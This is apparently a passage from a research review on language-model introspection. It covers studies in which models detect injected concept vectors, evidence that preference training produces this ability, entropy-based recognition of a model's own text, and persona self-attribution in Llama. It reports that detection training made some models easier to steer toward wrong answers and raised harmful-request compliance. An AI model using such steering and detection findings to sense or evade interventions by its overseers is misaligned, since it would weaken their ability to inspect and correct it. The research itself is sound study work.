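In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect and name injected concepts. They used 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. After training, Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9%, named the right concept 71.2% of the time, and raised no false alarms. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections.

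This detector had learned to recognise a particular family of interventions rather than anything unusual. A trained Gemma model correctly ignored random noise of the same size 94% of the time. It also missed nearly all concept vectors computed by methods that gave very different directions from those in training.

Detection did not help the models resist steering. All five models tested on factual questions became easier to steer towards wrong answers, by 4 to 25 percentage points. The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a school mathematics test from 82.8% to 13.0%, and raised the share of harmful requests Qwen 2.5 32B complied with from 1% to 23% before any steering.

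Detection in these models results from an added training objective, so it is weak evidence about what ordinary training produces. Macar and colleagues' version is more informative because they trained only one constant vector, which they added to Gemma's activations, and left all the model's weights unchanged. Detection of new concepts rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms, which suggests that most of the mechanism already existed in the model.

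### Where the ability comes from

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it to play the Assistant, the character that answers users. This post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference training often follows, in which the model is trained on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

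None of the base models that Lindsey tested could tell injections from control trials, and Macar and colleagues found the same in Gemma's base model. It said "yes" in roughly 40% of trials whether or not there was an injection. At the same injection strength, the post-trained model also said "yes" to about 40% of injections, but it never did so on control trials. Post-training gave the model a reliable "no" that injections could suppress. This fits the gate features, which had a much weaker form of this pattern in the base model.

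They then retrained an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from its supervised stage in several ways. The scores are detection minus false alarms, in percentage points, so a negative score means that the model reported more injections when there were none:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | −11.5 |
| More supervised training, on the better answers | −13.5 |
| Preference training | +14.4 |
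| Preference training with the pairs shuffled | +0.6 |
| Preference training with the pairs reversed | −21.8 |

The base model scored +8.4 when preference training was applied directly to it. Training on any one subject in the data was enough, and no particular subject was necessary. Nobody designed this training to teach models to detect injections, so the ability is a by-product of learning to prefer some answers to others, not of learning to predict text. Macar and colleagues do not know why preference training has this effect.

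The ability extends beyond the Assistant. Gemma still detected some injections, with no false alarms, when the researchers swapped the user and Assistant roles or removed them. Detection became unreliable when they framed the task as a story about an AI or a conversation between two named characters.

### Recognising its own text

Byrnes's argument about self-models predicts that a passive observer has little reason to model itself, and a base model is close to a passive observer. G. and Lindsey tested a related prediction by measuring how uncertain a model is about the next word:

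H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H = −Σ p ln p measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, where p is the probability of each possible word. H is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when only two words are possible and both are equally likely. Each of five models was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading answers by any of the other four. The base version of Llama showed no such difference.

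In an OLMo model, the difference appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the Assistant's turn. Preference training extended it to other text. This only partly matches the prediction, because both kinds of training used fixed collections of text. The model's own words never became its later inputs, so training still gave it no direct incentive to recognise them. G. and Lindsey suggest instead that training makes the model more confident in the Assistant's turn, so it rarely produces words it gave a low probability, and that such predictable text in its input makes it more confident still. They found this last effect even in a base model.

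Low uncertainty is an implicit kind of recognition that the model may not be able to report. Llama uses a different mechanism to report that someone has prefilled its answer. G. and Lindsey split the effect of swapping Llama's stored question into two parts, and the part involving surprise and uncertainty did not affect the report.

### The Assistant among other personas

If a model gets a "self" from being trained to play the Assistant, playing another character should affect which text it recognises as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B summarise 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. G. then showed the summaries to the model, as each persona and as the ordinary Assistant, and asked whether it had written them.

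The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. Each persona claimed its own summaries with a higher probability than any other persona did, 0.78 on average. But the claims were often lopsided. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30.

For the personas least like the Assistant, the best of the three predictors that G. compared was

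H_Assistant(text) − H_persona(text)

or how much less uncertain the persona is than the Assistant about the same text. Suppose a summary leaves the Assistant with an average uncertainty of 1.5 and the pirate with 0.9. The difference is 0.6, and the larger it is, the more likely the pirate is to claim the summary. G. tried every other persona in the Assistant's place. For seven of the eight most distinctive personas, the Assistant was among the three best of the 23 reference points. For personas that resemble the Assistant, it was among the worst.

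G. suggests that a persona in effect compares how likely it and the Assistant are to be the author, but calls this speculative. The evidence is mostly correlational and comes from one model. G. chose the predictor for each persona according to its distance from the Assistant. For personas left out of the analysis, the predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the personas' actual claims, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

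*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives separate evidence that the Assistant persists underneath other roles. It identifies features in Gemma that bring out the Assistant's traits in other speakers, including one that makes a persona describe itself as an AI. With one exception, these features affected characters Gemma was playing but not characters in stories it was telling.

Recognising a persona's writing is not introspection in Lindsey's sense, since it concerns the style of a text and not the model's current state. Calling any of the answers correct is also odd, because the same network wrote all the summaries. Llama recognises a character by comparing it with the Assistant, the character its developers designed and trained it to play. The recognition itself is a by-product, since nobody trained the model to identify its own writing.
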